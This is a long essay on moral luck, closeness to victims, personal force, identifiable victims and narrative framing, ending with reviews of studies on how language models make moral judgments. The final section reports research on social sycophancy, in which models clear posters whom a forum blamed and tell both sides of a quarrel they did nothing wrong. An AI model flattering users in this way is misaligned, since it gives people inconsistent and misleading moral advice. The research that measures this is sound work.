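The evidence matters less when we already know how the driver behaved. We know that Sally and John drank equally, so we learn nothing new from the child's death about how drunk Sally was. We could still learn something about how dangerous it is to drive in that state. A reader who isn't sure whether leaving a two-year-old near a bath is dangerous may likewise learn something from what happened to Anna's son. But Beth did the same thing, so the reader should conclude that she took the same risk as Anna.

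This suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. If people treat outcomes as evidence, those who read both stories should judge Beth about as harshly as others judge Anna alone. If hindsight distorts their judgment, they should become more lenient toward Anna once they see that the same choice could have ended well. Both explanations predict that the gap will shrink, so a smaller gap alone doesn't show that the original reaction was a bias.

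How large a risk was can also differ from how large it should have seemed at the time. The children's deaths show that the toymaker's supplier had not solved its lead problem, but the toymaker didn't know this when he bought the paint. As Kneer and Machery point out, law and most ethical theories define negligence by the probability of harm at the time of action. Someone who treats the deaths as proof that he should have known about the lead is using evidence he didn't have then.

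### What the outcome can properly change

Many people would still punish Anna more after comparing her with Beth, and neither hindsight nor evidence explains why. A simpler explanation is that they think the outcome should count for punishment but not for wrongness. If so, the outcome's effect should depend on which question people are asked, and its effect on punishment should survive comparison. The results fit both predictions fairly well. But depending on the story, about half or more of the participants gave both agents the same punishment, so this opinion is common but not settled.

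Compensation is an easier case, although none of these experiments asked about it. How much Sally owes the child's family depends on what they lost, and John owes nothing because nobody lost anything. Sally can owe more than John without being a worse person or driver. *Mens Rea in Moral Judgment and Criminal Law*, a handbook chapter on the mental states that crimes require, distinguishes this civil liability from sentencing, where the amount of harm may also count.

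Punishment is harder to justify in this way. If the aim is to deter drunk driving, punishing every drunk driver severely, including John, would deter more people than reserving severe sentences for those who kill someone. In 1989, the philosopher David Lewis explored a different defence, which treats heavier punishment for those who cause harm as a kind of lottery. Sally and John ran the same risk of going to prison when they drove, so the law treated them equally, even though only Sally lost. This may make the system fair, but it gives no reason to think that she deserves more punishment than John.

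Even people who think the outcome should affect punishment may give it too much weight when they see only one version of a case. In the flood story, the outcome affected punishment nearly twice as much when people read only one ending as when they read both. Kneer and Skoczeń point out that the outcome can be a legitimate reason for a harsher sentence, and hindsight can still make the sentence harsher than the judge would think right on reflection.

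The remaining possibility is that resultant luck does affect how much blame someone deserves. In that case, careful judges should still blame Sally more after comparing her with John. But most of Kneer and Machery's participants did not blame the unlucky person more when they compared a similar pair. This counts against the assumption that nearly everyone thinks luck affects blame, but it doesn't refute the view, because most people could be wrong.

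A defender could point out that Sally is to blame for a death and John is not, but this may mean only that Sally is to blame for more things, not that she is more to blame. The defender has a better argument against the control principle. Suppose a third drinker, Dan, fully intends to drive home but finds his car battery flat. If luck can't affect blame, Dan seems just as blameworthy as John, and John just as blameworthy as Sally. Many people who accept that John is as blameworthy as Sally will hesitate to say that Dan is as blameworthy as John. They then have to explain why luck in what Dan gets the chance to do should affect blame when luck in what happens afterwards does not.

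People disagree about whether outcomes affect wrongness, as distinct from blame. Some consequentialists, who judge acts by their results, think the right act is the one that actually turns out best. On that view, Sally's drive was worse than John's, even if the two are equally to blame. But most people who ask whether it was wrong to drive home are asking about the choice, given what the driver could have known, and the outcome is at most evidence about that.

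How Sally should feel is a separate question. If she felt no worse than John, most of us would think something was wrong with her. This doesn't depend on fault, since Williams's lorry driver did nothing wrong and we would still expect him to feel terrible. So a friend can think it right for Sally to feel much worse than John without thinking her decision to drive was any worse than his.

### Outcome effects in language models

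A limited search found no study that compared language models' moral verdicts on matched stories about lucky and unlucky agents. The closest evidence concerns hindsight. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) reports that Almeida and colleagues (2024) repeated a study of hindsight in judgments of legal responsibility and found much larger effects in models than in people. Those models are now well out of date. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) found that models' judgments of negligence depended on social norms even more than people's did, but that finding doesn't show whether a bad outcome makes the same conduct seem more careless to models.

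Nakayashiki tested whether bad luck affects the practical decisions of 11 current models. Each model read about an agent that had to do a routine job, such as sending invoices, with one of two tools. A log showed that one tool had worked 80–93% of the time and the other 50–70%. In the most revealing condition, the agent sensibly chose the better tool, which failed by chance. The model then wrote a lesson for future use. In a new session, the same model read the log, the report of the failure and its lesson, and chose a tool for the next job.

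The models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, but only 0.4% of the time when Nakayashiki replaced the lesson with an irrelevant note. News of the failure therefore hardly misled them unless it was combined with the lesson they had drawn from it. The effect was 4 percentage points when the log included a statement that failures were independent, and 18 points when it didn't. Without that statement, it might be reasonable to treat a recent failure as a sign that the tool was broken. The effect was small or absent in five of the models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Telling the models, before they wrote the lesson, to judge the decision by what was known when it was made lowered the overall rate to 7.5%.

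The result concerns choosing a tool, which is not a moral judgment and involves no blame, but it suggests a risk for a chatbot that gives advice about a quarrel or an accident. The user usually writes the account after learning how things ended, and a summary such as "she should have seen it coming" may mislead a model more than the bare fact that something went wrong.

To test moral luck directly, researchers could give a model Sally's story and John's in separate conversations and ask several questions about each. How much the outcome should affect the answer would depend on the question. If the model said driving home drunk was wrong only in Sally's case, the outcome would be biasing its judgment of the choice. But the child's death would be the most important fact in deciding what Sally owed the family, so the model should take it into account there.

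## Closeness to the victim and vivid suffering

Most people would do more for their own child than for a stranger's, and more for a stranger drowning in front of them than for one drowning abroad. They may also react more strongly when someone describes a victim's suffering in detail. Moral theories differ on which of these factors should matter, so, as with outcomes, the same-facts test alone can't settle the question.

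### Distance

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Peter Singer (1972) imagines walking past a shallow pond in which a child is drowning. Wading in would ruin your clothes, but hardly anyone thinks that is a good reason to walk on. Singer explains this by the principle that if we can prevent something very bad without giving up anything morally significant, we ought to do it. The principle has no exception for distance, so Singer thinks someone who can save a child abroad by giving money to famine relief has the same kind of duty as the person at the pond.

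Singer accepts that being near someone can make it easier to see what help she needs and to provide it. Distance then matters only as evidence of whether help will work, and he argues that modern communication and transport have made it much weaker evidence.

The philosopher Frances Kamm objects that the pond and the famine differ in too many ways besides distance. At the pond, you are the only person who can help, you can see the child, and one rescue ends the emergency. In *Intricate Ethics* (2007), she describes two cases that are more alike. In both, you are visiting a foreign country where many children are drowning, you alone know about it, and you can save one by putting $500 into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. The children are in a pond beside you in one case and in a distant part of the country in the other. Kamm thinks your duty is stronger when they are beside you, and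 concludes that distance itself can matter.

Most people may not share Kamm's reaction. Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann's *Deconfounding Distance Effects in Judgments of Moral Obligation* (2013) reports five experiments that separated distance from things that usually accompany it, such as how directly the agent learns of the need and how effective the agent's help would be. Distance alone made no difference to how strongly people thought the agent was obliged to help. Kamm could still be right, but her argument depends on a reaction that these experiments did not find in ordinary people.

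### Family and friends

Singer's principle also leaves out family ties, which many philosophers find harder to accept. Bernard Williams wrote about a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. A moral theorist might try to justify saving her with a principle that permits husbands to save their wives in such situations. Williams replied that a husband who needs this principle has "one thought too many". His wife might have hoped he would save her simply because she was his wife.

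In *Relationships and Responsibilities*, Samuel Scheffler (1997) gives a more general defence, arguing that valuing a friendship for its own sake partly consists in seeing your friend's needs as giving you reasons to act that a stranger's needs don't. Someone who recognised no special responsibilities to her friends would therefore not value them as friends. Scheffler also takes seriously the objection that such responsibilities add to existing advantages. A person with devoted friends already has something good, and their duties to her give her a further claim on their help, while someone with no friends has neither the friendships nor that further claim.

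Favoring one's family is consistent with Hare's requirement that moral judgments apply to everyone. "Parents should put their own children first" mentions no particular person, so a father who relies on it must accept other fathers putting their children first too. Many consequentialists accept a similar rule because children generally do better when particular adults are responsible for them. They disagree with Williams and Scheffler mostly about why family ties count and how much harm to strangers those ties can justify.

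Some roles also require people to set personal ties aside. A surgeon may spend her own savings on her brother's treatment, but she may not move him up the waiting list for a kidney.

It also matters whether the close relationship is that of the person being judged or the person judging. If Maya broke her promise to Tom because her father had collapsed, her relationship to her father is a fact about the case. If the person judging Maya is her sister, the sisters' relationship is a circumstantial factor and should not affect the verdict.

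### Harm done with one's own muscles

Closeness can also be physical. Earlier researchers had suggested that people reject Push, the footbridge version of the trolley case, partly because it involves touching the victim. Greene, Cushman and colleagues (2009), in *Pushing Moral Buttons*, proposed a different factor, which they called personal force. An agent uses it when his own muscles produce the force that hits the victim, whether through his hands or through a rigid object such as a pole. Firing a gun doesn't count, because an explosion drives the bullet, and neither does opening a trapdoor under someone, because gravity makes him fall.

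The researchers gave each group one of four versions of the footbridge case, in which Joe can save five workmen by making another workman fall onto the tracks. Greene's later book *Moral Tribes* (2013) gives the share of people who approved in each version.

| How Joe makes the man fall | Close to him | Touches him | Personal force | Approved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pushes him by hand | Yes | Yes | Yes | 31% |
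| Pushes him with a pole | Yes | No | Yes | 33% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a nearby switch | Yes | No | No | 59% |
| Opens a trapdoor with a distant switch | No | No | No | 63% |

People rated the act as more acceptable when it was done with a nearby switch instead of the pole (d = 0.40). The effects of touching the man and of standing near him could be due to chance.

Participants might have rejected pushing because they doubted it would work, so Greene and colleagues asked them how likely the plan was to turn out as described, better, or worse. Those who expected a worse result rated the act as less acceptable, but the effect of personal force remained after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. Doubts about the plan therefore do not fully explain the effect.

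A second experiment suggested that personal force matters only when the agent intends the harmful contact. In two of its cases, Joe has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch, and a man is in his way. In one version, Joe has to run across and will knock the man off, a side effect he can foresee but doesn't intend. People found this about as acceptable as cases with no personal force. In the other version, Joe has to push the man out of the way, and people found this less acceptable than any other case. The man's death doesn't help stop the trolley in either version, but the researchers counted the push as intended because Joe had to make a separate movement to get past.

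They found a similar pattern when they reanalysed ratings of 19 older dilemmas on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). When the harm was a means to a good end, the average rating was 2.92 with personal force and 3.58 without it. When the harm was a side effect, the averages were 4.53 with force and 4.25 without. So even without personal force, using someone as a means seemed worse than harming them as a side effect.

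*Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma* (Bago, Kovacs and colleagues, 2022) repeated the experiments with 27,502 people in 45 countries. In the trolley cases, personal force made the act less acceptable by d = 0.38 in the Eastern cluster of countries, 0.51 in the Southern and 0.29 in the Western. It had a similar effect in stories about throwing someone off an overloaded speedboat.

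Bago and colleagues left 80.6% of the participants out of their main analysis. More than half of the full sample were already familiar with such dilemmas, and others had failed attention checks or found the material confusing. Excluding so many people would usually be a serious concern, but the effect of personal force was about the same when the analysis included the familiar participants.

They were less certain that force matters more when the agent intends the harm. They measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect versus no effect, and treated values above 10 as strong. In the trolley cases, the evidence was overwhelming in the Western cluster, but the Bayes factor was only 9.4 in the Southern cluster and 0.6 in the Eastern. When they included the familiar participants, the evidence became very strong in the Southern cluster but remained weak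 in the Eastern (2.9).

*Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* describes an earlier study in which people in all 42 countries ranked three trolley cases in the same order, but people in Eastern countries found the sacrifices less acceptable overall than people in Western countries did.

### Whether to discount a reaction to force

Greene argues that we should discount these reactions. *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* (Kumar and May, 2019) summarises one version of his argument: the intuition that pushing is wrong comes from a fast, largely emotional system that evolved to handle situations common when people lived in small groups, so we shouldn't trust it on unfamiliar modern problems. Singer has argued along similar lines, and both think utilitarianism survives this criticism better than its rivals.

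Greene also argues, more briefly, that personal force affects our verdicts but has no moral importance, so we should ignore the part of our reaction that depends on it. He imagines a friend who phones from a footbridge to ask whether she should kill one person to save five. Nobody would answer that it depends on whether she will use her hands or a switch. The reflection test supports his argument, since few people who noticed that force had influenced their verdict would defend that influence.

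Selim Berker (2009) replied in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the science adds little to such arguments because no experiment can show that a factor is morally irrelevant. In his view, the premise that it is irrelevant is itself a moral intuition, and once we accept it, we no longer need to know which parts of the brain are active when people reject pushing. Kumar and May agree that such arguments need a moral premise, but consider this acceptable if the premise is more plausible than the beliefs under attack. They also point out that people can't discover everything that influences their beliefs through introspection. Participants in Greene's experiments probably didn't know that replacing a pole with a switch would change their answer, so the experiments provide information that reflection alone could not.

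Kamm's objection is about which factors explain our verdicts. In one of her cases, a trolley is heading for five people sitting on a large turntable. You can push the turntable to swing them out of the way, but it will then hit and kill a bystander. Kamm thinks pushing it is permissible, even though the force that kills him comes from your own muscles. The case was a problem for Greene's older theory about "up close and personal" harm. It is less of a problem for the 2009 theory, because the bystander's death is a side effect and force seems to matter mainly when the harm is intended.

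On Kamm's view, the verdict depends mainly on how the victim's death is related to the rescue, so dropping a man through a trapdoor to stop a trolley with his body is as wrong as pushing him. If she and Greene both hold that force is irrelevant, they agree that the two acts deserve the same verdict. But Greene concludes that we should accept both acts and Kamm that we should reject both, and the same-facts test can't decide between them.

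In *Solving the Trolley Problem* (2016), Greene concedes that personal force and intention together don't explain every result. Suppose Joe can send the trolley around a loop of track, where it will hit a man whose body stops it. Greene notes that people respond differently to this case than to the trapdoor cases, although all of them involve using a man as a means without personal force. Something else must affect these verdicts, and it could be morally relevant. This illustrates what Kumar and May call the debunker's dilemma, which is that it is often hard to find an influence that is both clearly irrelevant and able to explain most of a belief.

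Personal force might still be good evidence about the person who uses it. Someone who can push a stranger to his death may have less aversion to violence than someone who can only flip a switch, and others might reasonably be more wary of him. That would be a reason to judge Joe's character differently in the two cases, but it doesn't show the act itself was worse.

### One named child or millions

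Someone who reads that a famine threatens three million people knows more about the total suffering than someone who reads about one hungry girl, but may do less about it. Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007), in *Sympathy and Callousness*, tested this by paying people $5 for an unrelated task and then inviting them to donate some of the money to Save the Children. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, and saw her photograph gave $2.83 on average, compared with $1.17 for those who read statistics about food shortages affecting millions of people in Africa. Psychologists call this the identifiable victim effect.

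The researchers explained the effect to other participants before asking them to donate. These participants gave $1.36 if they read about Rokia and $1.26 if they read the statistics. In another experiment, people gave $2.38 when they read only about Rokia and $1.43 when they also read the statistics.

The effect may be much smaller than these figures suggest. A meta-analysis by Lee and Feeley (2016) found an average correlation of only 0.05 between identifying a victim and helping. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2023), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, reanalyzed its data and found signs that journals had favored positive results. They also repeated two of the original experiments with about 1,000 people and found no identifiable victim effect. However, their participants gave away imaginary money, so the replication doesn't rule out an effect when people give real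 money.

The experiments measured donations, but vivid detail could also affect moral judgments. It could distort a judgment by making one person's suffering seem more important than other people's. It could also correct a judgment, because most of us can read a number such as three million without feeling anything, and a photograph of one child may bring our response closer to what the facts deserve. On this second view, the people who gave $1.17 gave too little.

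Learning about the effect made people in the original study more consistent, but they became so by giving less to Rokia rather than more to the millions. Being consistent doesn't show that their new judgment was right. They may have corrected their sympathy for Rokia when they should have corrected their indifference to everyone else.

Vivid detail is most likely to distort a verdict when it describes only one side of a conflict. A judge who hears a burglary victim describe her sleepless nights, but hears nothing about how prison would affect the burglar's children, may understand the first harm better than the second. The victim's suffering is relevant, so rather than ignore it, the judge could try to imagine the children's situation in as much detail and see whether the verdict changes.

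### Benefits, suffering and family ties in language models

Language models also respond to vivid suffering and family ties. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, built a set of cases called Contextual MoralChoice to measure this. They started with hard dilemmas from an earlier collection, each pitting a moral rule such as "do not kill" or "do not break the law" against some benefit. They used GPT-4o to write up to three variations of each dilemma and checked them by hand. The final set has 302 base dilemmas.

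In one of them, a criminal gang is holding hostages at an unknown location, and the only way to save them is to kill the gang's leader. The model has to choose whether to kill him. The table describes the three variations.

| Variation | What changes in the hostage case | Number of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits stated | Killing the leader "could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes by the gang" | 269 |
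| Suffering described | A recording carries the hostages' "terrified screams and desperate pleas for help" | 138 |
| Stranger replaced by someone close | The hostages are "your family" | 178 |

Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 models, including GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1, which newer versions have since replaced. They asked each model about every case 60 times. They used three phrasings of the question and both orders of the two options, with ten repetitions of each combination, and averaged over all of them. This gives an estimate of how likely the model is to break the rule that doesn't depend on one wording or order. They then calculated

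shift = P(breaks the rule in the changed case) − P(breaks the rule in the base case).

For people, the same formula uses the share who would break the rule in place of the probability. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, an average of 56.8% would break the rule in the base version and 69.0% when the case involved someone close to them. The shift is 0.690 − 0.568 = 0.122, or about 12 percentage points toward breaking the rule.

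Nearly all the models also shifted toward breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. Those that strongly favored following the rule in the base cases shifted about as much on average as the others. Extended reasoning made little difference in the two models tested with it, except that it reduced Qwen3 8B's response to stated benefits from 17.5 points to 11.6.

The size of the shift depended on the rule. Averaged across models, a close relationship raised the probability of killing by 4 points and the probability of depriving someone of pleasure by 16. Someone who thinks family ties should affect moral judgments would want roughly this pattern, since a tie that justifies depriving a stranger of pleasure may not justify killing him.

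Sauter and Schirmer also measured the flip rate, which is how often the added details changed a model's more likely choice. To find out whether the flips came from close cases, they calculated the share of base cases in which the probability of breaking the rule was between 0.4 and 0.6, which they call boundary mass. Models with more close cases generally flipped more often, but DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 flipped often despite having few, so the added details must have overcome clear initial preferences.

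### How the models compare with people

Most models responded most strongly to stated benefits, while people responded most to the close relationship (0.122), then to described suffering (0.105) and stated benefits (0.083). Sauter and Schirmer suggest that people react intuitively to suffering and family, while models respond to reasons stated in the text. They had told participants to go with their gut, which may have contributed to the difference.

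However, the survey doesn't establish that people respond more to family than to stated benefits, because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (0.05 to 0.19 for the close relationship and 0.04 to 0.13 for stated benefits). Most participants were under 35 and European, and some of the models' averages come from more than ten times as many dilemmas as the human averages.

Sauter and Schirmer also asked whether a model that agrees with people on the base cases responds to the changes as people do. They classified each answer as breaking the rule, following it or undecided. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people most often, on 13 of the 20 base cases. OpenHermes 2.5, a small open model, agreed on only 7, but for two of the three variations, the cases where its answers shifted most were more similar to those where people's answers did. Sauter and Schirmer conclude that agreeing with people on the base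 cases is largely separate from responding to the changes as they do.

Their published figures suggest a closer connection. Across all 22 models, agreement with people on the base cases correlates at about 0.6 with how well the shifts match people's, averaged over the three variations. Part of this could be mechanical, because people and models have little room to shift on a case where nearly everyone already breaks the rule. OpenHermes shows that agreement on base cases doesn't guarantee agreement on shifts, but it may be an exception.

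The survey is also too small to measure shifts in individual dilemmas well. If the 132 participants divided evenly among the four versions of a dilemma, about 33 people answered each. The standard error of one dilemma's shift would then be about 12 points, as large as the average shift. Even a model that responded exactly as people do would match these noisy figures only loosely.

### Which of the changes are facts about the case

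Sauter and Schirmer describe their variations as small changes to the text that keep the physical consequences the same, but this is doubtful when a variation states a benefit. In the base version of the hostage case, nothing suggests that killing the leader would prevent further crimes, so adding that benefit gives the model another reason to kill him. A model that becomes more willing to do so may be responding properly to new information. In other dilemmas, the benefit may already be obvious from the base version, so a large shift would look more like a framing effect.

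Replacing strangers with "your family" changes a fact about the case, so the same-facts test permits different verdicts. Singer and Williams disagree about whether the verdicts *should* differ. As in Shaw and colleagues' first experiment, a model that chooses to save "your family" may also be predicting what most people would do rather than judging what they ought to do.

Adding the screams comes closest to changing only how the case is presented, since any reader of the base version could guess that the hostages are frightened. But the screams also confirm that guess and may suggest that the danger is urgent.

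Some of the shift may have nothing to do with morality. The study had no control with irrelevant added text, although Shaw and colleagues had found that even a neutral story changed some small models' answers. Extra length could explain the effects of benefits and suffering, which added 10 to 12 words to the average case, but it can't explain much of the effect of a close relationship, which added only one or two.

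All three variations also favor breaking the rule. None describes the gang leader's pain or makes him your brother. A model that tends to choose whichever option the text makes more attractive would produce the same results as one that gives careful weight to suffering and family. Researchers could distinguish the two by adding equally vivid details that favor keeping the rule.

### Turning the response up or down

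Sauter and Schirmer also changed how strongly one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, responded to the variations. Each layer of a model produces a list of numbers, called activations, that later layers use. They recorded the activations for a base case and for its variation, and took the difference. They then averaged the differences over many cases, giving more weight to those in which the model's answer had shifted further toward breaking the rule. The resulting direction, *s*, roughly represents the influence of, for example, a family tie.

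While the model was answering new cases, they added a multiple of this direction to its activations *h*:

h′ = h + αs.

They then rescaled the result to its original length. A positive α made the model respond more strongly to the variation, and a negative α made it respond less. At α = −5, the average shift disappeared or became negative for all three variations. Scores on tests of general knowledge, language and ethics fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

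This shows that a developer can adjust the model's sensitivity, but not how sensitive the model should be. Sauter and Schirmer suggest that a legal system might need little sensitivity and a personal assistant might need more. They don't recommend simply copying people, whose preference for their own relatives may be a bias.

A single setting also affects very different cases in the same way. Suppose a developer makes a model less responsive to family ties so that it won't help an official give her brother a government contract. It may then give too little weight to family when a woman asks whether to miss a friend's wedding because her own mother is dying. A good judge would disregard the family tie in the first case and give it great weight in the second.

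## Who tells the story and how the verdict is requested

Tom and Maya would tell the story of the missed flight differently, even if both stuck to the facts. Their listener could also be asked for a one-word verdict, a reasoned opinion or advice. Experiments on people have mostly varied who performs an imagined act, while experiments on language models have varied the narrator, the narrator's remarks and the instructions.

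### Whether "you" may do what Jim may not

Bernard Williams invented a case in which a traveller called Jim comes across soldiers about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers Jim a deal: if Jim shoots one villager himself, the captain will let the others go. Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013), in *Moral intuitions*, gave this case to 40 undergraduates and 62 professional philosophers. Half of each group read about Jim, and the other half read a version in which the traveller was "you". They also gave 49 philosophers the Switch version of the trolley case, which Nadelhoffer and Feltz had tested on undergraduates in 2008.

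| Claim | Group | Agreed when the agent was "you" | Agreed when he was Jim or John |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is obliged to shoot one villager | Undergraduates | 19% | 53% |
| The agent is obliged to shoot one villager | Philosophers | 36% | 9% |
| The agent may divert the trolley | Undergraduates | 65% | 90% |
| The agent may divert the trolley | Philosophers | 89% | 64% |

Psychologists call this kind of difference an actor–observer bias. It conflicts with Hare's requirement that a judgment about one person apply to anyone in the same position. Tobia and colleagues consider the possible defence that philosophers think they act from better motives than ordinary people like Jim. They reply that anyone offering this defence would have to show both that philosophers believe this and that the belief is true.

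These results don't fit well with the common suspicion that we excuse in ourselves what we condemn in others. The undergraduates were lenient with themselves in one way, since few thought they had a duty to shoot. But in the trolley case they were stricter with themselves, and less willing to say that they could divert the trolley. In both cases they were reluctant to endorse killing when they would have to do it themselves. The acts were also all hypothetical. To test for leniency, researchers would have to compare people's verdicts on their own real acts with other people's verdicts on the same acts.

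The effect may not exist. The groups were small, and the undergraduates' answers about Jim's case correspond to 4 people out of 21 and 10 out of 19. Schwitzgebel (2012) describes unpublished pilot studies he ran with Fiery Cushman on much larger groups. In one, terrorists are about to kill a group of hostages, and one of them, Nancy, can escape with eight children only if she kills a fellow hostage. The other hostages will die whatever she does. On the 1-to-7 scale from the trolley study, where higher means morally worse, thousands of people without graduate degrees gave the killing an average of 4.3 whether the agent was Nancy or "you". Philosophers averaged 4.2 for Nancy and 3.9 for "you", a difference that could be due to chance. Horvath and Wiegmann included a case of this kind in their study of framing and concluded that the bias is probably a "non-effect" in both philosophers and laypeople.

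Schwitzgebel and Cushman did find a difference when they made "you" the *victim*. People without graduate degrees rated Nancy's act at 3.6 in that version and at 4.1 when she killed someone else, while philosophers' ratings hardly changed. Schwitzgebel calls these findings preliminary, and the pattern did not appear in some other cases. If the difference is real, it may be defensible, because a victim's consent is a fact about the case, and people can accept a sacrifice on their own behalf that they have no right to accept for a stranger.

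### Retelling a quarrel without the forum's language

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study of 2,939 Reddit posts is the most detailed test of how narration affects language models' moral judgments. The posts come from the forum "Am I the Asshole?", where readers can answer that the poster, the other party, everyone or nobody was at fault, or that they need more information. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B chose among the same five verdicts.

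The researchers made eleven altered versions of each post, in three groups.

| Kind of change | Example | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Surface edits (3 versions) | A remark that the day was unusually warm | 7.5% |
| Narrator's remarks (6 versions) | "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Point of view (2 versions) | "I" becomes "the main person" | 24.3% |

The effect of surface edits was hard to distinguish from the noise floor of 4–13%. Changing the point of view altered 17.2% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 30.2% of Qwen's, clearly above that floor. For 37.9% of the posts, verdicts stayed the same under surface edits but changed with the point of view. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that models treat narrative perspective as morally informative.

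The name "point of view" is misleading, though, because most of the instability appeared without any change of narrator. Posts on the forum are in the first person, and one of the two rewrites kept them that way. It only removed the forum's language, so that a post ended with "Am I at fault?" instead of the forum's usual question. This version still changed 21.3% of verdicts, compared with 27.3% for the third-person version.

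Two other things changed along with the text. The instructions for the original posts named the forum, and a model that recognises it may imitate its readers, who usually side with the poster. The labels also differed. On the forum, the verdict that clears the poster also blames the other party, but in the instructions for the first-person rewrite, the matching label meant only that the poster was not in the wrong. A model that thought nobody was at fault could choose either that label or the one for "no one". The 24.3% combines these influences with the effect of narration, and the study can't separate them.

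The third-person rewrite may also have removed relevant facts. In one example, "he" became "their partner", which hides the man's sex. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva acknowledge that such rewrites can subtly alter how much control or intention a reader attributes to someone.

Both rewrites made models less likely to blame only one party and more likely to blame everyone or no one. Of the 5,640 verdicts that changed, 1,852 went from clearing the narrator to blaming them and 1,254 went the other way. The rest changed without affecting whether the narrator was to blame. So the models blamed the narrator somewhat less often when they read the forum post in the narrator's own words, though the rewrites gave no reason to judge the narrator more harshly.

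### What narrators say about themselves

Six of the altered versions added a remark by the narrator. Three of the remarks counted against the narrator, who expressed guilt, said that other people disapproved, or admitted to having behaved this way before. The other three were favorable to the narrator, who claimed to have done nothing wrong, said that other people approved, or complained that the other party always acted like this.

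Reported disapproval had the largest effect, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 4.3 percentage points. Reported approval changed 9.1% of verdicts, the fewest of the six and only slightly more than a remark about the weather did. Self-justification backfired, raising the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 points. Across all three favorable remarks, 1,404 verdicts went from clearing the narrator to blaming them, and 938 went the other way.

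This is some evidence that models don't simply adopt the user's opinion of himself. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva suggest that the models treat self-criticism as honest and self-defence as suspicious.

That could be good reasoning. Suppose that friends who hear your side of a quarrel support you 90% of the time when you are right and 70% of the time when you are wrong. Their support is then about 1.3 times (90/70) as likely when you are right as when you are wrong, while their disapproval is three times (30/10) as likely when you are wrong as when you are right. By the evidence test, a judge should give more weight to a report that your friends blamed you than to one that they backed you, as the models did.

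An admission of past behaviour is also new information. If a man who shouted at his wife over a gift adds that he has reacted this way before, the shouting is harder to blame on one bad day. He has little reason to make this up. As with Leo's theft conviction, a judge can still give the admission too much weight, since his earlier outbursts don't show who started this quarrel.

It is harder to interpret why self-justification backfired, because the edits that added it often removed something too. The researchers had told the program that rewrote the posts to delete statements that conflicted with the added one. In one post it deleted "I felt bad for blowing up". In another, a man had questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious, and ended by asking whether he was wrong to question it. The program replaced his question with a statement that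 he had done nothing wrong, and three of the four models went from blaming nobody to blaming him. Remorse and willingness to listen are facts about a person, so the models may have been reacting to their absence rather than to the self-justification.

### Requesting the same verdict in another way

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also varied the instructions, using 1,200 of the original and altered texts. Under the standard instructions, models gave a verdict and then an explanation. In a second version, they gave the explanation first. A third version put the instructions in the system message, where a developer tells a model how to behave before the user writes anything. Verdicts agreed across these three structured methods only 67.6% of the time.

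Asking for an explanation first could improve a verdict, because the model works through the case before it commits itself. A judge who changes her mind after thinking has done nothing wrong. Moving the instructions has no such excuse, yet on 100 unedited posts it changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts and 11% of Claude's. (The wording of the instructions also changed slightly, which may account for some of this.)

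The researchers conclude that the form of the request matters more than anything they changed in the stories, but the comparison is unfair. They chose the 1,200 texts to include equal numbers of each of four verdicts, so GPT-4.1 had blamed everyone or no one in half of them. Those verdicts were the least stable in the study. In the full set of posts, more than half of the verdicts blamed the other party, and those were the most stable. Any change would therefore have appeared to have a larger effect on the smaller set, and the researchers don't report how often the models would have given different verdicts there if asked twice in the same way.

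A fourth method gave the models the post with no instructions, which is closest to how people use a chatbot. The share of replies that put the narrator alone at fault fell from 38.2% to 9.2%, and about a fifth of the replies to unedited posts gave no verdict. A smaller model, GPT-4.1-mini, sorted these free-form replies into the five categories. Its labels matched those of each of two human readers only about half the time, partly because it put too many replies in the no-verdict category. But even if every reply in that category had blamed the narrator alone, the share would have risen only to about 30%. Models do seem to blame the person asking less often when they aren't told to act as a judge.

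Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. Four reasoning models, including o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, still changed 19.4% of their verdicts. Verdicts agreed across the three methods less often when models rechecked their conclusions under all three (37.9%) than when they never rechecked (76.2%). Models are likely to check more when a case is close, so rechecking probably didn't cause the disagreement. All the models in the study are now well out of date, and a limited search found no replication with current ones.

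### Telling both sides they did nothing wrong

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with or flattery of the user. Most early tests checked whether a model would endorse a user's factual mistake. Cheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Social Sycophancy*, extended the idea to personal advice, where there is often no agreed answer. In one test, they gave eight models 2,000 posts from the same Reddit forum, each with a most popular comment that blamed the poster. On average, the models said the poster was not at fault in 42% of cases, with individual models ranging from 18% to 65%. One poster had found no bins in a park and left bags of rubbish hanging on a tree. GPT-4o called the intention to clean up "commendable".

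This figure doesn't show that the models were flattering anyone. A model that is lenient with everybody would also disagree with the forum, whichever side told the story. The forum's readers may also be too harsh, or the most popular comment may be unrepresentative.

A second test by Cheng and colleagues avoids these problems by using each quarrel twice. It takes a post whose author the forum cleared, retells the conflict from the other party's perspective, and has the model judge both versions. For example, someone asks whether they were wrong to get angry at their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. In the other version, the mother asks whether *she* was wrong. If the model tells both that they did nothing wrong, the pair counts as moral sycophancy. As *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) explains, favoring both users requires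 inconsistent moral judgments, so nobody has to know which side was right.

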